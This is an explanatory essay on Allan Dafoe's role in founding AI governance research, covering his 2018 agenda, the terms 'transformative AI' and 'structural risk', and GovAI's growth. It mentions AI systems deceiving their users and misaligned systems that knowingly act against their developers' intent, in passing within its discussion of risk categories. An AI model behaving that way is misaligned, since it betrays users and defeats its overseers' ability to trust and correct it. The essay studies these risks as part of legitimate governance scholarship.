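# Allan Dafoe's influence on building AI governance as a research field

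## The research agenda that mapped the field, 2016 to 2022

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. He directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Between 2016 and 2022 he wrote or co-wrote several of the texts that introduced newcomers to AI governance. The main one is his *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda of about fifty pages.

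AI governance is the study and practice of how people make decisions about advanced AI, and of the institutions and norms that would help them decide well. It is usually paired with AI safety. Dafoe distinguishes the two by subject, with safety researchers working on how to build AI systems and governance researchers working on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. For example, a safety researcher might study how to train a model that does not deceive its users, while a governance researcher might study whether a company with rivals close behind will take the time to do so.

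### Before the agenda

Dafoe came to AI from the study of war. At Yale, according to the Oxford Martin School's biography, he studied peace between great powers: the causes of the "liberal peace" (the observation that liberal democracies rarely fight one another), and reputation and honour as motives for war. He also developed statistical methods for identifying cause and effect. He moved to AI gradually. When he spoke at Stanford in January 2018, CISAC's announcement, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), still introduced him as an assistant professor at Yale who was "beginning research" on the international politics of AI.

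His second institution was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its staff used mathematics, philosophy and social science to study what the Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* page calls "big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects". That interest is close to longtermism, the view that affecting the long-term future, including the risk of human extinction, is a leading moral priority. This influence shows clearly in the agenda, where Dafoe argues that people neglect advanced AI partly because its harms and benefits spill across borders and generations. He says openly that he is writing for readers who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

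Others had entered the field before Dafoe. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Dafoe's agenda recommends it as a rich overview, pointing to its chapters on how fast machine intelligence might grow and whether one project could gain a decisive lead. Bostrom also had a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center from 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) traces Dafoe's later programme back to it. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* records that Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn released a working paper in December 2016 on what good policy towards machine superintelligence would have to achieve. The same review mentions Miles Brundage, who was building a game-theoretic model of openness in AI research and later completed a dissertation on responsible AI governance at Arizona State University.

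Other research centres and funding emerged elsewhere, and very little of this depended on Dafoe. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and, from 2016, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In New York, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker set up the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of systems already in use, such as bias and surveillance. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* reports a $27 million fund, announced in January 2017, for work on the ethics and governance of AI.

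Dafoe started the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with Bostrom as co-director. FHI announced it in its review of the last quarter of 2017. Dafoe presented the program as a continuation of earlier work. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that FHI scholars had been thinking about AI governance for a long time and that almost a dozen of them had now come together in one group. He also mentioned a document he was writing to organize the questions.

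### What the agenda contains

Dafoe finished a first draft of the research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote most of it, with substantial help on several portions, and thanks nearly forty people, including Bostrom, Brundage and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. He defines AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems.

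Dafoe imagines a leading laboratory realising, in a year's time, that a big push would probably give it new superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months. These might be in cyber-operations, persuasion, lie detection, military strategy or AI research itself, and nobody knows which will come first or how they will combine. The scenario raises the questions of what the laboratory should do, whom it should tell and what governments should have arranged beforehand. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. The scenario suits a political scientist because it turns a distant possibility into a decision that an organisation with rivals must make by a deadline.

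He then sets out four sources of catastrophic risk, crediting Daniel Dewey with suggesting the clear statement of them:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors could move power from the public to elites and leaders, and keep it there.
- Great-power war, possibly nuclear. AI could tempt a state to strike first, or speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it.
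- Superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values. Racing makes this worse, since safety work probably takes time and money.
- Value erosion from competition. Even without a disaster, each actor may have to keep giving up things it cares about in order to stay competitive.

Only the third of these is the central danger in *Superintelligence*. The first two are old subjects of political science, and neither depends on a machine that outthinks people at everything. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He concludes from this that good institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. Someone who thinks the technical problem of controlling a superhuman system may have no solution will doubt that good institutions are close to sufficient.

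The rest of the agenda divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparing the task to building a new city. The *technical landscape* is like the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* is like the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and the ways of stopping them from harming one another. *AI ideal governance* is like the master plan. In the Stanford talk seven months earlier, he had used "AI governance" for both the whole problem and the third cluster, which had its own name by August.

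**The technical landscape.** One question is whether progress will be sudden and broad, and Dafoe gives a simple model of how it could be. In the model, progress equals the scarcest of three inputs, such as computing power, data and insight, so f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z). If computing power and data are both at 1 and insight is at 0, progress is 0. A single discovery that raises insight to 1 immediately raises progress to 1, because the other inputs were available but unused. He calls such an unused stock an "overhang".

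Dafoe also asks how much safety adds to the cost of developing a system, and groups opinion into rough bands of 1 to 10%, 10 to 100%, and more than 100%. Ordinary incentives may be enough if safety is cheap and a small lead is worth little, but if safety is expensive and the leader takes most of the gains, governments may need arrangements far more radical than any they have tried. He also asks how well outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, because any inspection regime depends on that ability.

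**AI politics.** Dafoe asks whether surveillance and persuasion technology will make totalitarian governments more durable, and when a state would take control of AI research or close it off. He also asks what could start an international race, and whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. His discussion of how to end a race is the most developed. He lists six conditions that favour cooperation between states and judges AI unpromising on four of them: agreement on what compliance means, ease of verification, low risk from a partner who cheats, and weak incentives to cheat. He sees more hope in a shared fear of unrestricted racing. He also counts on a "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West, a judgement that reflects when he was writing, in 2018.

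Dafoe describes four kinds of international body for enforcement, each stronger than the last. A safety agency would only set standards. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would also check compliance and authorise sanctions. A third kind could enforce the rules itself, and a fourth would hold a monopoly on developing the strategic technology. He considers the safety agency "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible".

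The leading question in **AI ideal governance** is what people would build together if they could cooperate well enough. Other questions include what publics, researchers, companies and governments want from AI, and what arrangement could prevent new extreme dangers while infringing least on freedom. Dafoe calls this cluster the least developed, both in the document and among people in the field. Drawing on his paper with Bostrom and Flynn, he also argues that it may be easier to agree on sharing the wealth AI creates now, while nobody knows who will own it.

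### The survey behind the forecasts

Dafoe's sense of urgency rested partly on a survey he had helped to run. He wrote in the agenda that experts gave about a 10% chance of radically transformative capabilities within a decade and about 25% within two. The figures came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), which first circulated in May 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that it was the sixteenth most discussed academic paper of that year.

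In May and June 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. The central question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates. The team fitted a probability curve to each set and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of such machines within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

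The answers varied with the wording of the question and the background of the respondent. Some respondents were asked a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could do every occupation, and the average probability they gave reached 50% only after 122 years. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Dafoe warned in the agenda that the forecasts were not especially reliable, because expertise in AI research does not make someone good at forecasting.

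*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the 50% point had moved from 2060 to 2047 between the later survey rounds of 2022 and 2023. Forecasts for many narrower milestones also moved substantially earlier over that year, and the date for automating all human labour came forward by 48 years. These shifts suggest that progress had surprised AI researchers.

### How readers used and judged it

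A governance course in the AGI Safety Fundamentals series, which introduces newcomers to risks from advanced AI, assigned the agenda's "International Security" and "AI Ideal Governance" sections as reading for its fourth week. This is roughly how Dafoe intended the agenda to be used. In the preface, he calls it "an introduction, not the introduction" and tells readers to skim most of it.

The most common complaint about the agenda is that much of it is a list. One early reader found the lists fairly comprehensive but thought that only the pages on avoiding a race did much to break the problem into parts. Dafoe had partly conceded this, warning that the text could feel like a "firehose" and did not set priorities. He left them out deliberately because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. That is a reasonable way to recruit people into a field that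 he still described as "in its infancy" in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which answers would change a decision. GovAI staff later compiled *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, which added research approaches and arguments for why each question mattered.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar whom Dafoe thanks in the agenda, later organized the field differently. In *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, he sorts work by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies what various actors could do about it, or recommends a course of action. Dafoe's first two clusters fall mostly in the first category, where Maas covers, for example, the AI supply chain, public trust in developers, and existing regulation. Sorting the field this way requires a body of options and proposals, and few existed in 2018.

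### The Handbook chapter

Dafoe revised his account of the field in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, including Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 survey. The chapter dates from 2022, though the printed volume came out in 2024. It shares its main title, *AI Governance*, with the agenda, but in it Dafoe (2022) argues for an "expansive" field whose scope matches the size of the challenge.

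Dafoe's definition of AI governance loosened after the 2018 agenda. In the lecture slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) distinguished governance, the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, from good governance, a standard for those processes. The chapter keeps this distinction and includes the 2018 wording about navigating a transition only as "one formulation".

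Dafoe also revised his list of risks. He now groups totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence, so falling wages and political polarisation count among the main dangers. He places the alignment of AI systems beside the much older problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties under control, which he says societies have solved only unevenly. He had addressed the agenda to people who put extreme risks first, but he now asks the field to welcome other motives. He thinks the quarrel between AI ethics and existential safety is often misplaced and recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on present problems that will also help with extreme ones later.

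Dafoe replaces the three clusters with three theoretical lenses, each narrower than the one before. He views AI as a general purpose technology, like steam or electricity; as an information technology, like printing; and as an intelligence technology, which is where he puts bias, alignment and control. The lenses partly answer the complaint about lists, because a reader can derive expectations from them. General purpose technologies tend to make economies grow, create losers who resist, and have civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. If AI is one, that last feature will make arms control for AI hard.

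Dafoe had grown more cautious about what institutions could achieve. In 2018 he had written that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks and plausibly eliminate them. In the chapter, he ranks security competition between great powers among the hardest things in the world to govern. He says that building global institutions strong enough to govern powerful AI would be a historically unparalleled challenge, though the worst risks of that competition may ultimately require them.

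## "Transformative AI" and "structural risk": two terms and their spread, 2018 to 2026

Dafoe's writing also introduced newcomers to two terms. He took "transformative AI" from Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and lowered the threshold for what counts. "Structural risk" goes back to a short 2019 article by Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale. Later writers have often used the term more narrowly.

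### Definitions of transformative AI

In 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI as potential future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Older terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what a person's mind can do, describe AI's abilities, while Karnofsky's describes its effect on society. A system could qualify without having every human ability, for example by contributing so much to science that some other powerful technology arrived early.

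Dafoe quoted this wording in his 2018 agenda to describe where AI was likely to lead this century. His own definition set a lower threshold: "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". In a footnote, he places it between Karnofsky's stronger definition, which covers AI with what Dafoe calls "revolutionary impacts", and the weaker everyday business use, in which reorganising an industry counts as transformation.

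Dafoe also writes in the footnote that a broad concept lets researchers contribute to the wider conversation about AI and learn from it, since most of that conversation is not about revolutions, but that it may distract them from the most important impacts and dilute their efforts. He chose a concept of intermediate breadth partly because huge changes can have small beginnings. Few people would have seen anything revolutionary in the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines. He also cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years and built an aeroplane two years later.

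The choice of threshold affects what the field studies. Suppose AI allowed one navy to find all of another's submarines. That could upset the nuclear balance within a few years while barely changing farms, factories or wages. It would meet Dafoe's definition, because that definition includes the word "power", but probably not Karnofsky's. The agenda's introduction uses the nuclear revolution as a benchmark, along with the industrial one.

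Dafoe later used a higher threshold. In a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, he and Baobao Zhang defined transformative AI as advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This definition is close to Karnofsky's and omits the earlier reference to power.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, collected these definitions and found all of them too loose for forecasting. They liked the term itself because it directs attention to systems that could change the world without resembling a human mind. They called Dafoe's 2018 definition circular because it explains "transformative" by "radical changes" without saying what counts as radical. They thought Karnofsky's definition and the one by Zhang and Dafoe avoided this problem, since a historical comparison gives some standard to measure against. But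 they found it far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would consist of, or how AI would bring it about. They also criticized an earlier definition by Gruetzemacher, based on economically useful work, for giving only a lower bound.

The charge of circularity is fair to Dafoe's sentence on its own, but less so to the agenda as a whole, where the nuclear comparison gives some idea of the scale he meant.

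Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed that a technology is transformative if it causes *irreversible* change in some important part of life. They then describe the change along three dimensions: how many areas of life it reaches, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons altered conflict between great powers suddenly and for good, but they reached fewer areas of life than electricity did. On this basis the two authors separate two levels:

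- *Transformative AI* would change society about as much as a single general purpose technology such as electricity or the internal combustion engine.
- *Radically transformative AI* would change it as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They put the "high-level machine intelligence" of Dafoe's 2016 survey here.

Dafoe's 2018 definition falls roughly at the lower level and Karnofsky's at the upper. The case for studying the lower level is that it will probably come first. People domesticated plants before the agricultural revolution and built steam engines before the industrial one. Dafoe had made much the same point about steam engines. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a jump straight to radical change was very unlikely, but that many people in AI policy had prepared mainly for one. Having two labels reduces the dilution Dafoe worried about.

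Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone admit that, even with their revision, nobody can say for certain in advance which systems will qualify, because both levels depend on a technology's effects.

This is awkward for a company that has to decide how to test a model before releasing it, and may help explain why Dafoe's employer, Google DeepMind, uses a different term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from AGI. The plans are for "Exceptional AGI", a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which a laboratory can test for. The paper uses "transformative AI" when reviewing other people's forecasts, such as Ajeya Cotra's of 2020. There the term means AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's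 threshold rather than Dafoe's.

Dafoe is one of the paper's thirty authors but not a core contributor, so its vocabulary is weak evidence of which terms he prefers. Still, it differs from his wording in 2018, when he wrote of "advanced AI" to avoid assuming that the systems would be general. His current job title, in frontier safety and governance, uses another term, "frontier".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from November, uses "frontier AI", which usually means the most capable models at the time, and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that match or substantially exceed the best human performance across important domains. Documents like these, which are about managing particular systems, use other terms where they might have used "transformative AI". The older term suits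 forecasting better, because a forecaster may want to know when society will change rather than what a given model can do.

### The 2019 article on structural risk

At the start of 2019, most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses an AI system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a forger makes a fake video to disrupt an election. An accident means that a system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal. Analysts who use it tend to look only at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed, and so recommend measures aimed at that step,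 such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits.

Their first example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway schedules were so tightly interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe even though it worked as designed and nobody misused it.

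Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third perspective, which they called structural. Social scientists use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives within which people act. To test whether a risk is structural, an analyst imagines that one agent had behaved differently, for example that a criminal had lacked access to the system or an engineer had been more careful. If the danger would have been much smaller, misuse or accident is a good description, but if it would have been about the same, its source is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

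They then describe two directions of influence. In the first, *AI changes the structure*. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and allow the victim to retaliate. By improving data collection and analysis, AI might let a state track missiles and submarines that had been safe, and perhaps destroy them. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI systems were used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They see similar mechanisms in hacking between states, where AI may help attackers more than defenders, and in the economy, where AI may favour very large companies or make it cheaper to replace workers.

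In the second direction, *the structure changes how people build and use AI*. The main example is from early 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian. The case looks different through each of the three lenses.

Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. Commentators had at first blamed the car's brittle vision system. On that view, the crash was an accident caused by a failure of perception, and the remedy was better software.

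The crash could be classed as misuse, since it began with a deliberate and arguably unethical choice, but the label fits poorly because nobody wished to hurt anyone. Punishing the engineers might have made others more careful, but it would have done little about the reasons they took the risk.

*As a structural failure*, it began with the engineers' wish to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and with competition from other companies. The remedy is to change the incentives, usually through regulation and legal liability that apply to every company, so that a cautious one does not fall behind.

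The Uber case also shows that the result of the test depends on which agent the analyst imagines changing, and on whether the question concerns one crash or the general rate of crashes. One engineer who left the brake on would have prevented this death, and a chief executive acting alone could have removed much of the pressure inside the company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk, which suggests they mean the general rate. They also allow that more and better engineers might have helped, and they present the structural perspective as an addition to the other two.

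The remedy is harder to find between countries, since no authority above them can make rules for all. The article quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could fail dangerously, but competition would create pressure to build them anyway.

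Zwetsloot and Dafoe make two recommendations. The first is to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy, because many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. Few of them outside economics, they say, had paid attention to AI. The second is to work on shared norms and institutions, since a country or company acting alone cannot remove pressure from its rivals. Such institutions need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and the political means to punish violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this. Both recommendations suited Dafoe's own project, since he was then recruiting social scientists to study institutions for AI.

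### From a perspective to a category

The article mostly uses the term structural *perspective*, and the phrase "structural risks" appears only in passing. Five months later Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cited the article and treated structural risks as a separate class from safety failures and misuse. They included joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. Their definition covers only the first direction of influence, from AI to society. Their whole paper is about the second direction, from society to AI, but they don't call it structural risk. They argue that competition may lead companies to spend too little on safety, and call this a collective action problem. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and the Lawfare article thanks Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage for their input, so this early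 citation shows the idea spreading among colleagues rather than to strangers.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to undo the shift. Structure, they wrote, is first of all a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural. One can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much it would fall if someone changed them. They still found it useful to name two groups of risks, which match the article's two directions:

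- *AI risks with structural causes* include the Uber crash. They also include harm from language models that researchers publish because their careers reward publication.
- *"Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI* include nuclear war after AI has exposed second-strike forces. The immediate cause of harm in this group need not be an AI system at all.

They also noted that the researcher Andrew Critch had essentially the same idea, which he called a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process that continues no matter who takes part in it.

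David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, replied under the post that it still conceded too much to the old division. He objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety. Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the post, largely agreed (*All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*). In his full reply under the post, he went further and called the categories an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. When something goes wrong, he wrote, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and it is often a mixture. Sorting risks by which cause is "mostly" responsible is little help when nobody can say what "mostly" means.

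Clarke's list works well for explaining a harm after it happens. The counterfactual test is still useful for choosing a remedy, because it makes an analyst ask whether changing one person or company would be enough.

Krueger suggested using a legal scale of blame instead, which runs from intent to side effects the person knew would happen, recklessness, negligence and finally accident. The Uber engineers would probably fall under recklessness or negligence, neither of which is covered by "accident" or "misuse".

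Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident, he wrote, absolves developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests that a villain planned it.

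Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the words have the opposite effect on him when the subject is a company's product. He said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical argument against "structural". He still thought it was often the better description, and worried that without it people would expect developers to solve the problem simply by being more careful, when their incentives discourage care.

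Steven Byrnes, another commenter, defended the older pair on practical grounds. He argued that newcomers tend to assume an AI catastrophe must be planned, and that a word for disasters the builders did not want helps to correct them. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. Much of this dispute is about what "accident" implies in ordinary English. The substantive part concerns the remedy, and Krueger's view is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that urging developers to be careful will not do much while competition rewards haste.

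### The term in 2025 and 2026

One reader in the same thread had first met the term in the Lawfare article, which was part of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Kyle Kilian's 2024 paper *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* examines the "structural risk dynamics" of AI, and its title repeats the article's contrast between structural risk and accidents or misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites both the article and Kilian's paper.

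The most prominent use of "structural risk" is in the Google DeepMind paper of April 2025, which also cites the Lawfare article. Shah and colleagues divide the ways AI could cause severe harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They split the older category of accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that its output will cause harm. Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless used "accidents" instead of "mistakes" when it announced the paper.

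Shah and colleagues keep the counterfactual test for structural risks and extend it to AI systems. They define these risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented merely by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. In a summary diagram, they instead describe harm where "no single agent is at fault", the connotation Shah had objected to two years earlier. The test does not measure fault, since if every company in a race cuts corners, all may be at fault, yet reforming one might still change little.

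Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of the paper's scope, saying that such risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. This agrees with the Lawfare article's conclusion that collective problems need collective remedies. The exclusion also means that the company's technical plan does not cover the risks Dafoe had helped to name. Shah and colleagues expect some of their work to help indirectly, since regulators could ask more of developers who know how to train a model to follow a loosely worded rule. They also hope the paper will encourage common standards and so reduce competitive pressure to neglect safety.

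Reports from 2026 are less closely connected to the 2019 article. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, has the same four headings as the DeepMind paper, which suggests that the term now also spreads independently of the article. Its example of a structural risk is companies deploying agents on a large scale as imperfect substitutes for human operators, and it calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, the last of which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The systemic category covers most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe said about AI's effects on structure, but racing between developers fits it less well, because a race can make a system dangerous before anyone deploys it.

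Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

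The experts also estimated the risks that would remain if governments and companies took practical countermeasures. Five still carried more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. They included unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power, but not competitive dynamics. The Lawfare article had also traced job losses and monopoly to structural mechanisms. These estimates suggest that a race may be easier to restrain than some of the slower changes that AI brings to an economy.

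## Hiring and training at GovAI, and what followed his departure

Dafoe was already hiring social scientists when he and Zwetsloot called for more of them in AI policy. He had started a small research group at Yale in 2016 and the Oxford programme in 2017, and GovAI dates its founding as a centre to 2018. It stayed small while he ran it. After he left for DeepMind in 2021, GovAI separated from Oxford and grew to several times its earlier size.

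### Growth at Oxford, 2018 to 2021

In the annual report for 2018, Dafoe reported five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates, and two new project managers who together filled one and a half posts. A year later, GovAI had seven researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators. By the end of 2020, it had nine researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. It published no headcount for 2021.

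The most competitive way to join GovAI was a fellowship, which it first ran in the summer of 2019, when more than 250 people applied and five got places. In 2020 it took seven fellows and accepted about 5% of applicants. People who wanted to stay longer could do an Oxford doctorate, for which the Future of Humanity Institute offered scholarships. Two doctoral scholars joined GovAI in 2019. That year a team member finished GovAI's first doctoral thesis, on how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each matured.

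GovAI's affiliates kept their jobs elsewhere. In 2018 they came from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich, and often spent time in Oxford. In 2020 they included people at OpenAI, DeepMind and GitHub. Some of them had earlier worked at GovAI, so affiliation also kept former colleagues connected to it. OpenAI researchers led a large report on how developers could make their safety claims checkable, and three of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates.

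Junior researchers could also write papers with the director. Dafoe co-wrote four of the six papers that GovAI placed at an AI ethics conference in February 2020, and his name comes last on all four, where many sciences put the senior author. In one, he and Toby Shevlane consider whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders in computer security, but they warn against assuming the same of AI research. Another proposes a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise to give away a substantial part of its profits if AI ever brought it an extremely large share of the world economy.

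Much of the money came through the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded £13.3 million to the institute as a whole, of which GovAI was only one part. Dafoe listed far smaller grants for GovAI itself: $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund for a grant on which GovAI collaborated with Baobao Zhang.

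### What Dafoe thought research was for

In September 2020 Dafoe published an essay, subtitled *Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, that explains why a research centre might put so much effort into people. He argues that a chief executive, a general or a head of state will at some point have to make an important choice about AI, and that research is useful if it has produced "assets" that help that person choose well. These assets include technical solutions and advisers whom the decision-maker trusts.

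He then contrasts two views of where the value lies. On the *product model*, funders pay for research mainly to get written answers to specific questions. This suits applied work with a well-defined goal, and his example is the search for a COVID-19 vaccine. On the *field-building model*, most of the value comes from the way research enlarges and improves the group of people who work on the subject. Dafoe estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. He names these other assets:

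- expertise from many disciplines, applied to AI governance;
- the competence researchers gain as a by-product of their work;
- authority and prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks;
- a larger field, with more contacts, better career paths and room for junior people;
- the screening, training, credentialing and placing of junior researchers.

GovAI was already doing much of this with its fellows and doctoral students. Prestige is the most awkward item, because giving authority to people with a certain outlook promotes that outlook whether or not it is right.

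His main argument for the field-building model is an analogy with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched what they would do to world politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that countries would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things no one could have planned for decades earlier, such as espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch presented a distorted version of it to the United Nations and argued for it badly.

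Dafoe concludes that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail. He still thinks trying to write one is worthwhile, because it prepares people to make a better plan when the time comes. Those people will need broad expertise and the trust of whoever has power "in the room". He says he has learned a great deal about the problem that he would find hard to put into writing, which may well be true but is difficult for an outsider to check.

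The analogy supports the case for written work more than Dafoe allows. Szilard got the idea from a novel, and the best attempt at a solution was a report. The negotiations failed even with brilliant experts on hand. Dafoe later studied the episode with Waqar Zaidi, and in a 2021 report they found that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

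Dafoe also argues in the essay that people worried about long-term risks from AI should build a "Metropolis", a hub with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". This follows from his uncertainty about how AI will develop. If the main danger is a single superintelligent agent that emerges suddenly, it makes sense to concentrate on AI safety and the few groups likely to build it. If AI instead spreads like electricity, or grows into a varied ecology of systems, the risks are scattered across many parts of society and the field needs people who understand those parts. Dafoe gives weight to all of these possibilities, and he admits that this makes it harder to set priorities because researchers can no longer rule out most topics at the start.

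### How good is the 80% estimate?

Dafoe does not explain how he reached the figure, or how and over what period to compare the value of a paper with that of a trained researcher. Nothing in the essay would show that 50% was wrong. In a footnote he also estimates, again without giving a method, that the written product is worth more in AI safety but still less than half of the total.

Dafoe remarks that researchers hold on to the product model partly because grants and careers reward them for it. As the head of a centre that trains people, he himself had an incentive to argue against it.

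He qualifies this claim. He thinks that even someone who wants to build a field may do best to concentrate on good research products. In the copy of the essay on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, this advice is addressed to "most people". Governments similarly award grants for basic research mainly on the merits of the research, although the public justification is usually the expertise and new businesses that come with it. He adds that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem grows urgent and demands a written solution, with the drafting of a constitution for a new institution as the extreme case.

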